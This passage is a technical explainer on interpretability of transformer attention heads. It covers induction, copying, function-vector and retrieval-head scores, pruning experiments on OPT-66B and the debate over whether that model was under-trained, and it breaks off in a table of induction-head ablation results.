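Ordinary text makes it hard to tell which operation a head performs. In the German translation prompt, a head at the second "ich" might attend to the earlier "mag" because "mag" followed the first "ich". But "mag" often follows "ich" in German, so the head might instead attend to any earlier word that could follow "ich", regardless of what preceded that word in the prompt. Both operations give the same result here.

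*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic study that gave the induction head its present definition, used random tokens to test for copying without help from patterns learned in training. No token in a random sequence makes another more likely, so when the sequence repeats, only the earlier copy helps the model predict the next token. The test also leaves out very common and very rare tokens. Bansal and colleagues, who adapted it for OPT-66B, dropped the most common 4 per cent of the vocabulary and the rarest 4 per cent.

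### Prefix matching

The prefix-matching score takes four steps:

1. Draw a sequence of $L$ different random tokens and repeat it, usually until there are four copies.
2. Run the model on the result and record the attention weights of every head.
3. At each token after the first copy, find all earlier occurrences of the same token, and add up the weights that the head gives to the tokens immediately after them.
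4. Average these sums over all positions after the first copy, and then over many random sequences.

With $\alpha_{i,j}$ for the weight that the head at position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $T$ for the total length, the score on one sequence is

$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{T-L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{T}\;\sum_{\substack{j<i\\ x_j=x_i}} \alpha_{i,\,j+1}.$$

Take the sequence "k p r t k p r t", which has two copies of four tokens. The score uses the four positions in the second copy:

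| Current token | Token the head should attend to | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| second k | first p | 0.9 |
| second p | first r | 0.8 |
| second r | first t | 0.7 |
| second t | second k, which followed the first t | 0.8 |

The average is 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.16, which is that high only because this sequence is so short. On 25 tokens repeated four times, the length Olsson and colleagues used, even attention would score about 0.03, so 0.8 is far above chance.

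Studies differ in the number and length of the random sequences they use. Olsson and colleagues averaged over ten sequences. Bansal and colleagues used 100, with 25 to 223 tokens in each copy, because OPT-66B can read much longer texts. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used 1,000 sequences of 50 tokens, each repeated once. Olsson and colleagues also put a start-of-text marker before the random tokens, and found that without it, some heads that do prefix matching on real text got anomalously low scores. This is probably because many heads put their attention weight on the first position by default, and behave differently when an ordinary token occupies it.

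### Copying

Prefix matching depends only on where a head attends, but two heads with identical attention can write quite different vectors. The copying score therefore tests what a head writes.

The researcher again uses random tokens, this time without repeating them. At each position, one computes the head's direct contribution to every logit, as in direct logit attribution. One then subtracts the average contribution, sets negative values to zero, and computes how much of the remainder belongs to the token that the head attended to most. If $s_v$ is the contribution to token $v$, $\bar s$ the average, $a$ the most-attended token and $S$ the set of tokens under comparison, the score at that position is

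$$\text{copy} = \frac{\max(0,\; s_a-\bar s)}{\sum_{v\in S}\max(0,\; s_v-\bar s)}.$$

Suppose a head at the end of "k p r t" attends mainly to "p" and contributes 0.2 to the logit of "k", 2.0 to "p", 1.2 to "r" and 0.2 to "t". The average is 0.9. Only "p" and "r" exceed it, by 1.1 and 0.3, so the score is the share of this excess that goes to "p", $1.1/1.4 = 0.79$. Bansal and colleagues convert the logits into probabilities before comparing them, and include only the tokens the head could attend to. Olsson and colleagues rescale the result to run from −1 to 1, so a negative score means the head mostly promotes tokens other than the one it attends to.

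A head can score highly on copying and still be useless for repeated text, because the test counts copying of any token the head attends to, relevant or not. Conversely, in models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that were good at prefix matching but had negative copying scores. These heads attend to the token that should come next but promote other tokens, which Olsson and colleagues do not explain.

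An induction head must score high on both prefix matching and copying. Both scores are continuous, so the number of induction heads in a model depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off. Yin and Steinhardt, for instance, count the top 2 per cent of heads by prefix-matching score as induction heads.

### The circuit behind an induction head

A single standard attention layer cannot perform induction. When a head at the second "k" compares its query with the key at the first "p", that key carries information about "p". But the head should attend to "p" because "k" comes before it, so an earlier component has to bring information about that "k" to the position of "p".

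In the simplest version, two heads in different layers do this together. A previous-token head in the earlier layer attends from every position to the one before it and writes the identity of that token into the stream. The stream at the first "p" then records both "p" and that "k" preceded it. The induction head, in a later layer, forms a query from the second "k", and its key matrix reads the part of the stream that the previous-token head wrote. The query and key match at the first "p", so the head attends there, regardless of which token "p" is. Its value and output matrices then read the identity of "p" and raise that token's logit.

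The Anthropic group had worked out this circuit in 2021 from the weights of two-layer models with attention heads but no FFNs. In small models of this kind, Olsson and colleagues also checked both scores against quantities computed from the heads' matrices, and the scores agreed well with those quantities. They could not make this check in models with FFNs.

The scores alone do not identify the circuit. GPT-2 appears to have another circuit that produces the same attention pattern. In this circuit, an earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then shifts that position forward by one. Either circuit can produce a high prefix-matching score because the score uses only the final attention weights.

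In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a test of how much of these heads' behaviour the textbook description covers. His group replaced each head's attention in two-layer models with an idealized pattern and measured how much of the loss increase from ablating the head this prevented. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention prevented 99 per cent of the increase. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token prevented about 65 per cent, and adding matches on two preceding tokens prevented another 10 per cent. About a quarter of the benefit from the induction head's attention therefore came from something outside the definition, even in models this small.

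### The evidence from training

Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads are responsible for in-context learning, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. They tracked 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from below 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. The training loss also had a visible bump then, which is unusual for a change in one kind of behaviour. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form the induction circuit, had neither induction heads nor the abrupt rise in in-context learning.

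The models' predictions changed as one would expect from induction. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred. It became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before.

Two things that appear together may still have a common cause. For example, models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction possible along with much else. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at a position with the key at the position before:

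$$k'_j = \sigma(\beta)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\beta)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\beta$ is a number that the head learns and $\sigma(\beta)$ lies between 0 and 1. A head with such keys can match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models made the jump too, and two-layer models made it sooner. This is good evidence that the ability to do induction is enough to produce the jump. It does not rule out that large models have other mechanisms as well.

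Ablation gave the most direct evidence, but only for small models. In the small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. For small models with FFNs, Olsson and colleagues call the ablation evidence suggestive, since heads and FFNs interact. They ran no ablations on the largest models, for which they had only about 15 snapshots each, so the evidence there is mostly correlational. The evidence also concerns the token-loss difference rather than few-shot accuracy, which appears to depend more on another group of heads that Yin and Steinhardt identified with a different operation score.

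### Carrying a task: the function-vector score

To complete the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" with "late", a model has to work out from the examples that the task is to give opposites, since "late" is not in the prompt to copy. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score for heads that carry this information about the task to the end of the prompt.

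For each task, they first ran the model on normal prompts and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might come before "short", which removes most of the information about the task. Finally they ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from the normal prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. With $\bar a^{h}_{t}$ for the average output of head $h$ on task $t$, and $\tilde x$ for a shuffled prompt with correct answer $y$, the score is

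$$\text{FV}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\tilde x}\Big[\,p\big(y \mid \tilde x;\; a^{h}:=\bar a^{h}_{t}\big) - p\big(y \mid \tilde x\big)\Big].$$

If inserting one head's average output raises the probability of "late" from 0.10 to 0.25 on a prompt, that prompt contributes 0.15 to the head's score. The inserted output is an average over many prompts, so it can carry only what the prompts for the task have in common, not the answer to this particular question.

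Todd and colleagues scored the 448 heads of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and selected the ten highest. The sum of these heads' average outputs on a task is the function vector for that task. When they added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, on prompts with no examples, accuracy over six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and French translation, rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 it rose from 8 to 84 per cent. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten good examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. The vector for opposites also worked in running text. After a phrase such as "When I think of the word" and then a word, GPT-J produced the word's opposite in most cases.

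Unlike the induction scores, the function-vector score comes from an intervention on real tasks, much like the experiment in which Lasnier and colleagues restored heads in corrupted translation prompts. It shows that a head's output is enough to partly recover the right answer. It doesn't show that the model needs that head, since other heads may carry the same information.

At the last token, the ten heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the answers in the examples, which resembles prefix matching. But some of them do not attend this way on other text with repeated tokens. Function-vector heads and induction heads may still be related. Yin and Steinhardt followed heads through training and found some that began with high induction scores, then lost them as their function-vector scores rose. They found no heads that changed in the other direction. A head's operation score therefore describes it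 only at the stage of training when it was measured.

### Finding a sentence in a long text

The retrieval-head score applies the idea of copying to long documents. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used the "needle in a haystack" test, in which the researcher inserts a short sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and asks a question that the needle answers. One needle was about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco.

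As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if two conditions hold. The position that the head attends to most must lie in the needle, and the token there must be the one that the model is producing. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set for which head $h$ meets both conditions, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 trials per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at different depths. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only 3 to 6 per cent of heads passed, and between 45 and 73 per cent scored exactly zero. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads badly damaged performance on the test in every model they tried, while disabling random heads did much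 less harm. Ma and Okazaki (2026) use essentially the same rule in *From Interpretability to Performance*.

The rule works only when the answer repeats words from the text. If a document mentions Paris and the question asks for a country, a head might attend to "Paris" and write a vector that promotes "France". It would get no credit, because the token it attends to is not the token the model produces.

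### Retrieving meaning without copying words

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, removed the requirement that the two tokens match. They compute how much each head adds to the logit of the correct answer from each position that it reads. This is direct logit attribution divided up by position:

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \; u_y^{\top} W_O v_j,$$

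where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, $W_O v_j$ is what the head would write if all its attention were there, and $u_y$ is the direction of the correct answer $y$ in the final matrix. In one of their illustrations the answer is the name "Yuki", and two heads read from the words "Eiffel Tower". One has an attention weight of 0.30 but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so its contribution is about zero. The other has a weight of only 0.08 and contributes 1.3. An attention-based score would rank them the wrong way round.

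Some heads promote the answer from everywhere in the text, for example because it is a frequent word. To cancel this effect, Gema and colleagues subtract what an average stretch of the remaining text contributes. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a text of $N$, the score is

$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j,$$

averaged over all the answer tokens that the model gets right. In their worked example, 12 needle tokens out of 3,000 contribute 4.7 in total and the other 2,988 contribute 58.3. The rest of the text adds more in absolute terms, but a stretch of 12 tokens from it adds only $58.3 \times 12/2988 = 0.23$. The score is therefore about 4.5.

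They tested the ranking on NoLiMa, a needle benchmark whose questions require an understanding of the inserted sentence. To disable a head, they replaced its query with an average one, which leaves its attention spread roughly evenly over the text. The intact Qwen3-8B model scored 0.401 on ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of overlap with the correct answer. After they had disabled 50 heads, the results on 800 new trials were as follows:

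| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Logit-contribution score | 0.000 |
| Same comparison of needle and other text, using attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Retrieval-head score from literal needle tests | 0.292 |
| Retrieval-head score from NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Random choice | close to 0.401 |

Disabling just the top five heads by logit contribution lowered the result to 0.321, while disabling the top five by either version of the older score did not lower it. The damage was not general, since knowledge of facts from training and simple arithmetic stayed near their normal levels when the retrieval heads were off.

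The attention-only row shows that much of the improvement over the older detector came from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, without considering what the heads write. In two of the six models that Gema and colleagues tested, the attention-only version did about as well as the full score. In Gemma-3-27B it did better, since removing the 20 heads it ranked highest left a ROUGE-L of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the full score. What a head writes is useful evidence in most of these models, but not all.

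One could also object that the result is circular, because the method picks heads that raise the correct answer's logit, so disabling them is bound to lower it. To address this, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which also make large contributions, and found almost no damage. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because a head that lowers the answer's logit when it reads the needle would also get a negative score, and we wouldn't expect disabling it to hurt performance.

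Like any direct measure, the score also leaves out effects through later components. On Qwen3-8B, only two of the score's top ten heads were among the top ten by activation patching. Gema and colleagues therefore claim that the selected heads matter as a group, but not that each one matters. Disabling the group also harmed literal retrieval in five of the six models, so its role is not limited to non-literal retrieval.

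### Capacity and use

Bansal and colleagues describe their prefix-matching and copying scores as measures of a head's capacity, which the head may not use on other inputs. Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 that copied at least part of the needle in every context tested, but the weaker retrieval heads were active only for certain words and contexts. When a model failed to find the needle and made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text.

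A head may also do things on natural text that its score does not reflect. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in their 13-billion-parameter model with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 on random tokens but a copying score of only 0.20. On a sentence given in English, French and German, it attended to the word in the earlier version that corresponded to the next word of the translation, even where the word order differed. Its direct contributions favoured the correct translation overall, though not at every word. A strict cut-off for copying would have excluded this head, and the random-token test does not show that it helps with translation.

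Two definitions of a head that carries the meaning of a task can both sound reasonable and still select very different heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares function-vector heads with heads whose outputs represent a concept in the same way across prompt formats. It reports that the two groups lie in similar layers but have almost no heads in common among the top 20.

Heads that perform an operation nobody has defined will not appear in any of these rankings. Olsson and colleagues found one through ablation in a six-layer attention-only model, but could not say what it does. It developed in the second half of training and was not an induction head, yet ablating it changed the model's predictions in much the same way as undoing the abrupt change that produced the induction heads.

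## What did both kinds of score show in a 66-billion-parameter model?

Bansal and colleagues computed an importance score for each attention head, along with scores for two operations, prefix matching and copying, to check whether the heads that tasks depend on also perform those operations. They used OPT-66B, then the largest openly available model of its type. Meta built the OPT family to match the sizes and performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 models (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*).

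### The experiment

The 14 tasks included three sets of science questions, three tests of common sense, and the eight reading and reasoning tasks in the SuperGLUE collection. Bansal and colleagues measured accuracy on each task with zero, one and five solved examples. They used removal scores for the FFNs and gradient estimates for the heads.

To prune the model, the researchers ranked its components by their scores for a given task and number of examples. They set the outputs of the lowest-scoring 10 per cent to zero and measured accuracy again, then did the same with the next 10 per cent, and so on up the ranking. They did not retrain the model or recompute the scores between steps.

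Keeping the scores fixed probably leads to an underestimate of how much of the model can be removed. Two heads that do the same job can both score low in the intact model, because either one can make up for the loss of the other, and the procedure then removes both. Recomputing the scores after each step would show that the second head had become important. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite earlier work in which simple rankings led to the same kind of underestimate.

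A more serious gap is that they report no control that removed the same number of heads at random. Without one, we can't tell how much of the model's tolerance is due to the ranking. The difference can be very large. In *Supernodes and Halos* (2026), removing half of the inner channels from the FFNs of OLMo-2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, raised perplexity ($e$ to the power of the loss) from 6 to about 15 when the channels were chosen using a good score, and to far more than 1,000 when they were chosen at random.

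### How much the model could lose

Bansal and colleagues could remove about 70 per cent of the attention heads (some 3,200 heads, with about 15 billion parameters) before average accuracy changed much. They could remove only about 20 per cent of the FFNs before accuracy dropped when the prompt had no examples, and about 10 per cent when it had one or five. On a few tasks, such as the common-sense tests PIQA and Winogrande, they could remove 30 per cent of the FFNs without much loss of accuracy when the prompt had no examples.

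These percentages exaggerate the gap between heads and FFNs because they count components rather than parameters. One FFN in OPT-66B has about 144 times as many parameters as one head, and removing 20 per cent of the FFNs deletes almost 9 billion parameters.

Bansal and colleagues then removed both kinds of component together, using rankings averaged over the tasks:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Heads removed | FFNs removed | Drop in average accuracy |
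|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 5 points |
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 6 points |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 4 points |

The zero-example setting removes about 24 billion parameters, or 36 per cent of the model.

Important heads clustered in the middle layers, regardless of the number of examples. Important FFNs were mostly in layer 31 or later. With zero or one example, removing any single FFN from the first 30 layers left accuracy on most tasks about the same or slightly better, but with five examples some of these early FFNs mattered too. The scores of the later FFNs varied widely. On two tasks, WSC (which tests what a pronoun refers to) and MultiRC (questions about long passages), removing one FFN could raise or lower accuracy by as much as 20 points. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model may need particular FFNs for harder or longer questions, but they did not test this.

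### Do different tasks depend on the same heads?

Bansal and colleagues compared the head rankings of every pair of tasks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. All the correlations were positive. ReCoRD, a reading task with long passages, had some of the weakest. In the zero-example setting, its correlation with both Winogrande and COPA, a test of cause and effect, was only 0.13.

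Even so, of the 30 per cent of heads that scored highest for ReCoRD, 71 per cent were also in the top 30 per cent for COPA, and 76 per cent were in the top 30 per cent for Winogrande. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 30 per cent.

The correlation and the overlap are hard to reconcile. If two tasks shared 71 per cent of their top 30 per cent of heads, and the order of heads within that top group and within the rest were unrelated between the tasks, the rank correlation would be about 0.37. A value of 0.13 is possible only if, within those groups, heads that rank high for one task tend to rank low for the other. Bansal and colleagues do not comment on this. The overlap is still well above chance, but it gives little information about the order of the heads.

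A more practical test was to prune heads using one task's ranking and measure accuracy on another task. Accuracy on COPA, Winogrande and ReCoRD barely changed until half the heads were removed, whichever ranking was used. With 70 per cent removed and no examples in the prompt, the ReCoRD ranking lowered accuracy on COPA and Winogrande much more than the other rankings did. The difference was smaller with one example and disappeared with five. At 70 per cent, accuracy on ReCoRD was higher with the ranking averaged over all tasks than with its own, which suggests that scores from a single task are noisy.

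The average ranking also worked on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions that was not used to compute it. Accuracy stayed within 1 to 2 points of the result with MathQA's own ranking. The average ranking worked less well on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage.

For the same task with different numbers of examples, the average rank correlations were moderate:

| Comparison | Average correlation over 14 tasks |
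|---|---|
| Zero and one example | 0.39 |
| Zero and five examples | 0.37 |
| One and five examples | 0.41 |

The correlation between the one-example and five-example settings is only slightly higher than the other two. One would expect a clearer difference if a separate set of heads handled solved examples.

The overlap across tasks supports the existence of a common set of important heads. Bansal and colleagues conclude that this set is responsible for in-context learning, but heads that the model needs for predicting any text would also rank high on every task. Ranking the heads on ordinary text, with no task, would help distinguish these from heads specific to in-context learning, but the study does not include that comparison.

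A later paper, *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025), found much less sharing. It looked for the heads behind three tasks in Gemma-9B: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an equation is correct, and whether a short word problem has the right answer. The researchers first removed heads from groups of five neighbouring layers to find the layers that mattered most. Within those layers, they searched for the smallest set of heads in which any ten would recover a quarter of the lost performance. They measured performance by whether a simple classifier could separate right from wrong examples using the model's final internal state.

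They repeated the search 20 times per task. With a loose cut-off that included weaker heads, the sets for grammar and equations overlapped by about 20 per cent. With a stricter cut-off, that overlap fell to about 9 per cent, and the sets for equations and word problems overlapped by about 10 per cent. The heads selected most consistently for each task had almost no overlap with those for other tasks, even though two of the tasks involve arithmetic.

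These figures are not directly comparable with 71 and 76 per cent, because Chowdhary and colleagues divide the number of shared heads by the number that appear in at least one set. On their measure, an overlap of 71 per cent between sets of equal size becomes 55 per cent, and two random sets, each containing 30 per cent of the heads, would score about 18 per cent on average. Much of the remaining gap may come from the size of the sets. Bansal and colleagues compared sets of about 1,400 heads. Sets that large can include many general-purpose heads, so two tasks can share most of their heads even if they depend on different ones at the very top of the ranking.

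The low overlap in Gemma may also come partly from the search method. The selected heads varied between trials of the same task, and Chowdhary and colleagues think that several different sets may do the same job. Some of the apparent difference between tasks could therefore be ordinary variation between searches. They also tested only one model with one group of search settings, so their result raises doubt that the most important heads are universal but doesn't refute it.

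### How much induction capacity survives pruning

Only a small group of heads in OPT-66B had high prefix-matching scores on repeated random tokens, and these were in layer 31 or later. High copying scores were more common and mostly appeared from layer 41 on. A few heads scored high on both, which makes them plausible induction heads.

To compare these scores with importance, Bansal and colleagues added up the prefix-matching scores of all heads and called the total the model's capacity for prefix matching. They did the same for copying. They then removed heads in order of importance, starting with the least important, and tracked how much of each total was left. If $s_h$ is the operation score of head $h$, and $K(p)$ is the set of heads that remain after removing a share $p$, the retained capacity is

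$$R(p) = \frac{\sum_{h\in K(p)} s_h}{\sum_{h} s_h}.$$

If a head's importance were unrelated to its prefix matching or copying, capacity would fall in proportion to the number of heads, and removing 40 per cent of them would leave about 60 per cent. Prefix matching held up better than this, with most of it surviving the removal of the first 20 per cent of heads and the steep decline beginning only after 40 per cent. The unimportant heads therefore contributed little prefix matching. Copying capacity fell quickly and steadily from the start, so many heads that mattered little for the tasks could still copy.

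Pruning preserved more prefix-matching capacity when the importance scores came from prompts with examples, as one would expect if induction helps the model use those examples. Pruning for HellaSwag or ReCoRD removed little induction capacity at first, while pruning for OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, removed more.

Bansal and colleagues take this as evidence that induction heads do more than copy repeated text, although later work disputes how much few-shot accuracy depends on them. The curves show only that importance and prefix matching tend to occur in the same heads, and the heads' positions could partly explain this. Hardly any head in the first 30 layers had a high prefix-matching score, so removing heads in any order that began with many early-layer heads would preserve most of the prefix-matching capacity at first. Comparing heads within the same layer would remove this effect.

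### Was OPT-66B under-trained?

Bansal and colleagues infer from the pruning results that large language models may be under-trained. Amazon Science applies this to OPT-66B and "quite likely other prominent LLMs". The argument is that OPT-66B does not need most of its heads for these tasks and would have used more of them with more training. This also motivates Bansal and colleagues' proposal to train models explicitly for induction.

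They connect the result with *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). For this study, DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size and training text. It found that the two should grow in equal proportion. The usual rule of thumb, named after the study's model Chinchilla, is about 20 training tokens per parameter.

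OPT-66B fell far short of that. The training corpus contained about 180 billion tokens, and the learning-rate schedule ran over 300 billion, so a model that completed the schedule would have seen some of the text more than once. For a model with 67 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues recommend 1.5 trillion tokens, five times as many. OPT-66B was not unusual for its time, but developers have since gone far beyond the rule, as *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) documents for the last two models in this table:

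| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| OPT-66B | 66 billion | 300 billion | 4.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2.46 trillion | 351 |

So the conclusion is right by the Chinchilla standard, and one does not need a pruning experiment to reach it. But the standard is about how best to spend a computing budget, and does not imply that parts of the model are idle. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens as

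$$\hat{L}(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that they fitted to their results. For any fixed $D$, a larger $N$ gives a lower loss. According to this formula, a model with 66 billion parameters predicts text better than one with 42 billion (roughly what remained of OPT-66B after the joint pruning), even if both train on the same 300 billion tokens. The additional parameters help, though the same computing would have achieved more with a smaller model and more text.

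The pruning results are also weaker evidence of idle heads than they seem, partly because some tasks left little room for accuracy to fall. Zhang and colleagues at Meta noted that on WSC and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OPT models scored about as well as always giving the most common answer would. MultiRC accuracy was low even for the intact model. Two of the test sets were also tiny. WSC had 104 questions, and CB, which asks whether a text supports a claim, had 56, so one changed answer on CB moves accuracy by almost 2 points. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy on both rose after Bansal and colleagues removed 70 per cent of the heads.

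Averaging over tasks can then hide damage. If accuracy could not fall on these four tasks, a 5-point drop in the average over all 14 would mean an average drop of 7 points on the other ten.

*Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) gives an example from a newer model, OLMoE-1B-7B. At 25 per cent pruning, accuracy rose from 71.5 to 75.5 per cent on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from 80.6 to 71.1 per cent on HellaSwag and from 53.4 to 47.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

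Accuracy also stays the same when a model becomes less confident but gives the same answer. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), a pruned LLaMA-7B model's accuracy stopped improving after about 10 million tokens of further training, while its perplexity was still falling at up to 60 million. Bansal and colleagues report only accuracy, so perplexity may have started to rise well before 70 per cent.

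The tasks cover only a small part of what the model learned to do. A head that contributes nothing to 14 sets of mostly short English questions may matter for dialogue or long documents. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that a layer can be redundant only for a given dataset and measure of performance. The same reasoning applies to heads. The transfer of rankings between the 14 tasks is some evidence against this worry, but the weaker transfer to LAMBADA, the task closest to ordinary text prediction, is a reason to take it seriously.

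Even truly redundant heads need not be a sign of too little training. Meta trained OPT with dropout, which sets a random tenth of the activations to zero at each step. This encourages a model to spread information across components so that it still works when some are missing. Longer training with dropout might therefore preserve spare heads. A component can also make a small but useful adjustment. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) makes this point about layers, which can contribute less and still compute something useful.

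### Are models with more training harder to prune?

If so much of OPT-66B was removable because it was under-trained, models trained on more data should tolerate less removal. The clearest support comes from quantization, which makes a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and rounded their weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values. Later checkpoints needed more values to keep the increase in loss to 0.5.

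*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached the same conclusion from more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints. This is good evidence that models use the precision of their weights more fully as training goes on, but only indirect evidence about heads, because a model could need more precise weights and still have unnecessary heads.

Work on whole layers is less favourable to the claim about OPT-66B. *CascadeFormer* (2026) cites a 2024 study by He and colleagues in which the redundancy of attention layers stayed stable throughout training, and takes this as a sign that the redundancy comes from the architecture. The 2024 study is the closest available test of the claim because it follows attention components during training.

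Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, found different patterns in different model families. They measured how similar the residual stream remains from layer to layer and combined the results into one number, the effective depth. Since layers only add to the stream, this number stays below 2 even in an idealized model where every layer adds something unrelated to the rest. The further a real model falls below the idealized model's value, the more its layers' additions resemble each other.

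In Pythia-1.4B, the gap shrank from 44 per cent after 2 billion training tokens to 26 per cent after 300 billion, which fits the idea that training makes layers more distinct. In three OLMo-2 models, the gap was about 40 per cent at the earliest checkpoints and stayed there, through 5 trillion tokens in the largest model. Networks with random weights had a similar effective depth to trained ones, so most of that depth comes from the architecture. Gahtan and colleagues warn against using the number to measure how many layers one can remove, and it was a poor guide to which layers to prune.

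Two experiments varied something other than the amount of data. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared a new architecture with the standard one after training both on the same 250 billion tokens. The two differed mainly in where each layer rescales the stream. When layers were removed one at a time, losing an early layer raised perplexity more in the new design than in the standard one, so the new design's early layers were less redundant.

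In *Logic Before Language* (2026), models trained first on formal logical derivations tolerated the pruning of up to 40 per cent of their weights better than models trained first on other artificial data. The study treats this tolerance as a sign of well-organized learning, which is almost the opposite of Bansal and colleagues' interpretation.

Models with far more training than OPT-66B still have parts that contribute little. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. Layers in the second half added much less to the residual stream than those in the first half, and skipping them had a much smaller effect on the output. By contrast, in the two models used in the *Post-LayerNorm* experiments, removing a deeper layer generally did more damage. Which layers matter least therefore seems to depend on the model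 or the test.

Heavily trained models can also lose a large share of their parameters. According to *COMPACT* (2025), large models including Llama 3.1-70B keep more than 80 per cent of their performance after losing 35 per cent of their parameters, almost the same share as joint pruning removed from OPT-66B. The damage may be somewhat greater than OPT-66B's 5-point drop, which would fit the under-training argument, but the pruning methods and tasks are too different to tell. *Olica* (2025) puts the limit for LLaMA-30B at about 40 per cent without retraining.

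A model can do without even more of its attention if it is retrained. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), an OLMo model went through extra training that penalized links between positions in its attention heads. It ended up using 0.44 per cent of them, while its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Most of the links were evidently unnecessary, although the model's weights had to change before it could work without them.

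More training probably makes models somewhat harder to compress, but Llama 3 was trained on almost 50 times as many tokens per parameter as OPT-66B, and removing some layers from its successor still has little effect. Being able to remove many components is therefore weak evidence that a model is under-trained. A better test would apply the same head pruning to successive checkpoints of one model, measure loss as well as accuracy, and compare each result with random removal.

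## Are the components that perform a known operation the ones a task depends on?

By 2024 many researchers regarded induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had linked them to the token-loss difference, and Bansal and colleagues had found high prefix-matching scores among the heads that OPT-66B needed for its tasks. But neither group had removed the induction heads from a large model and measured the effect on few-shot accuracy.

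### Removing the induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested this on Llama-3-8B and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2. They ranked the heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens, then replaced the output of each head in the top 1 or 3 per cent with its average over ordinary English text. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

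Their main tasks used invented rules, so that the model had to learn from the examples in the prompt. In one task, the right label for four letters is "Foo" if they repeat a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they don't. In another, a fruit and an animal ("grape shark") get "Foo", while a piece of furniture and a profession ("couch soldier") get "Bar". Guessing would give 50 per cent. With ten examples in the prompt, the results for 3 per cent of heads were as follows:

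| Model and task | Full model | Induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
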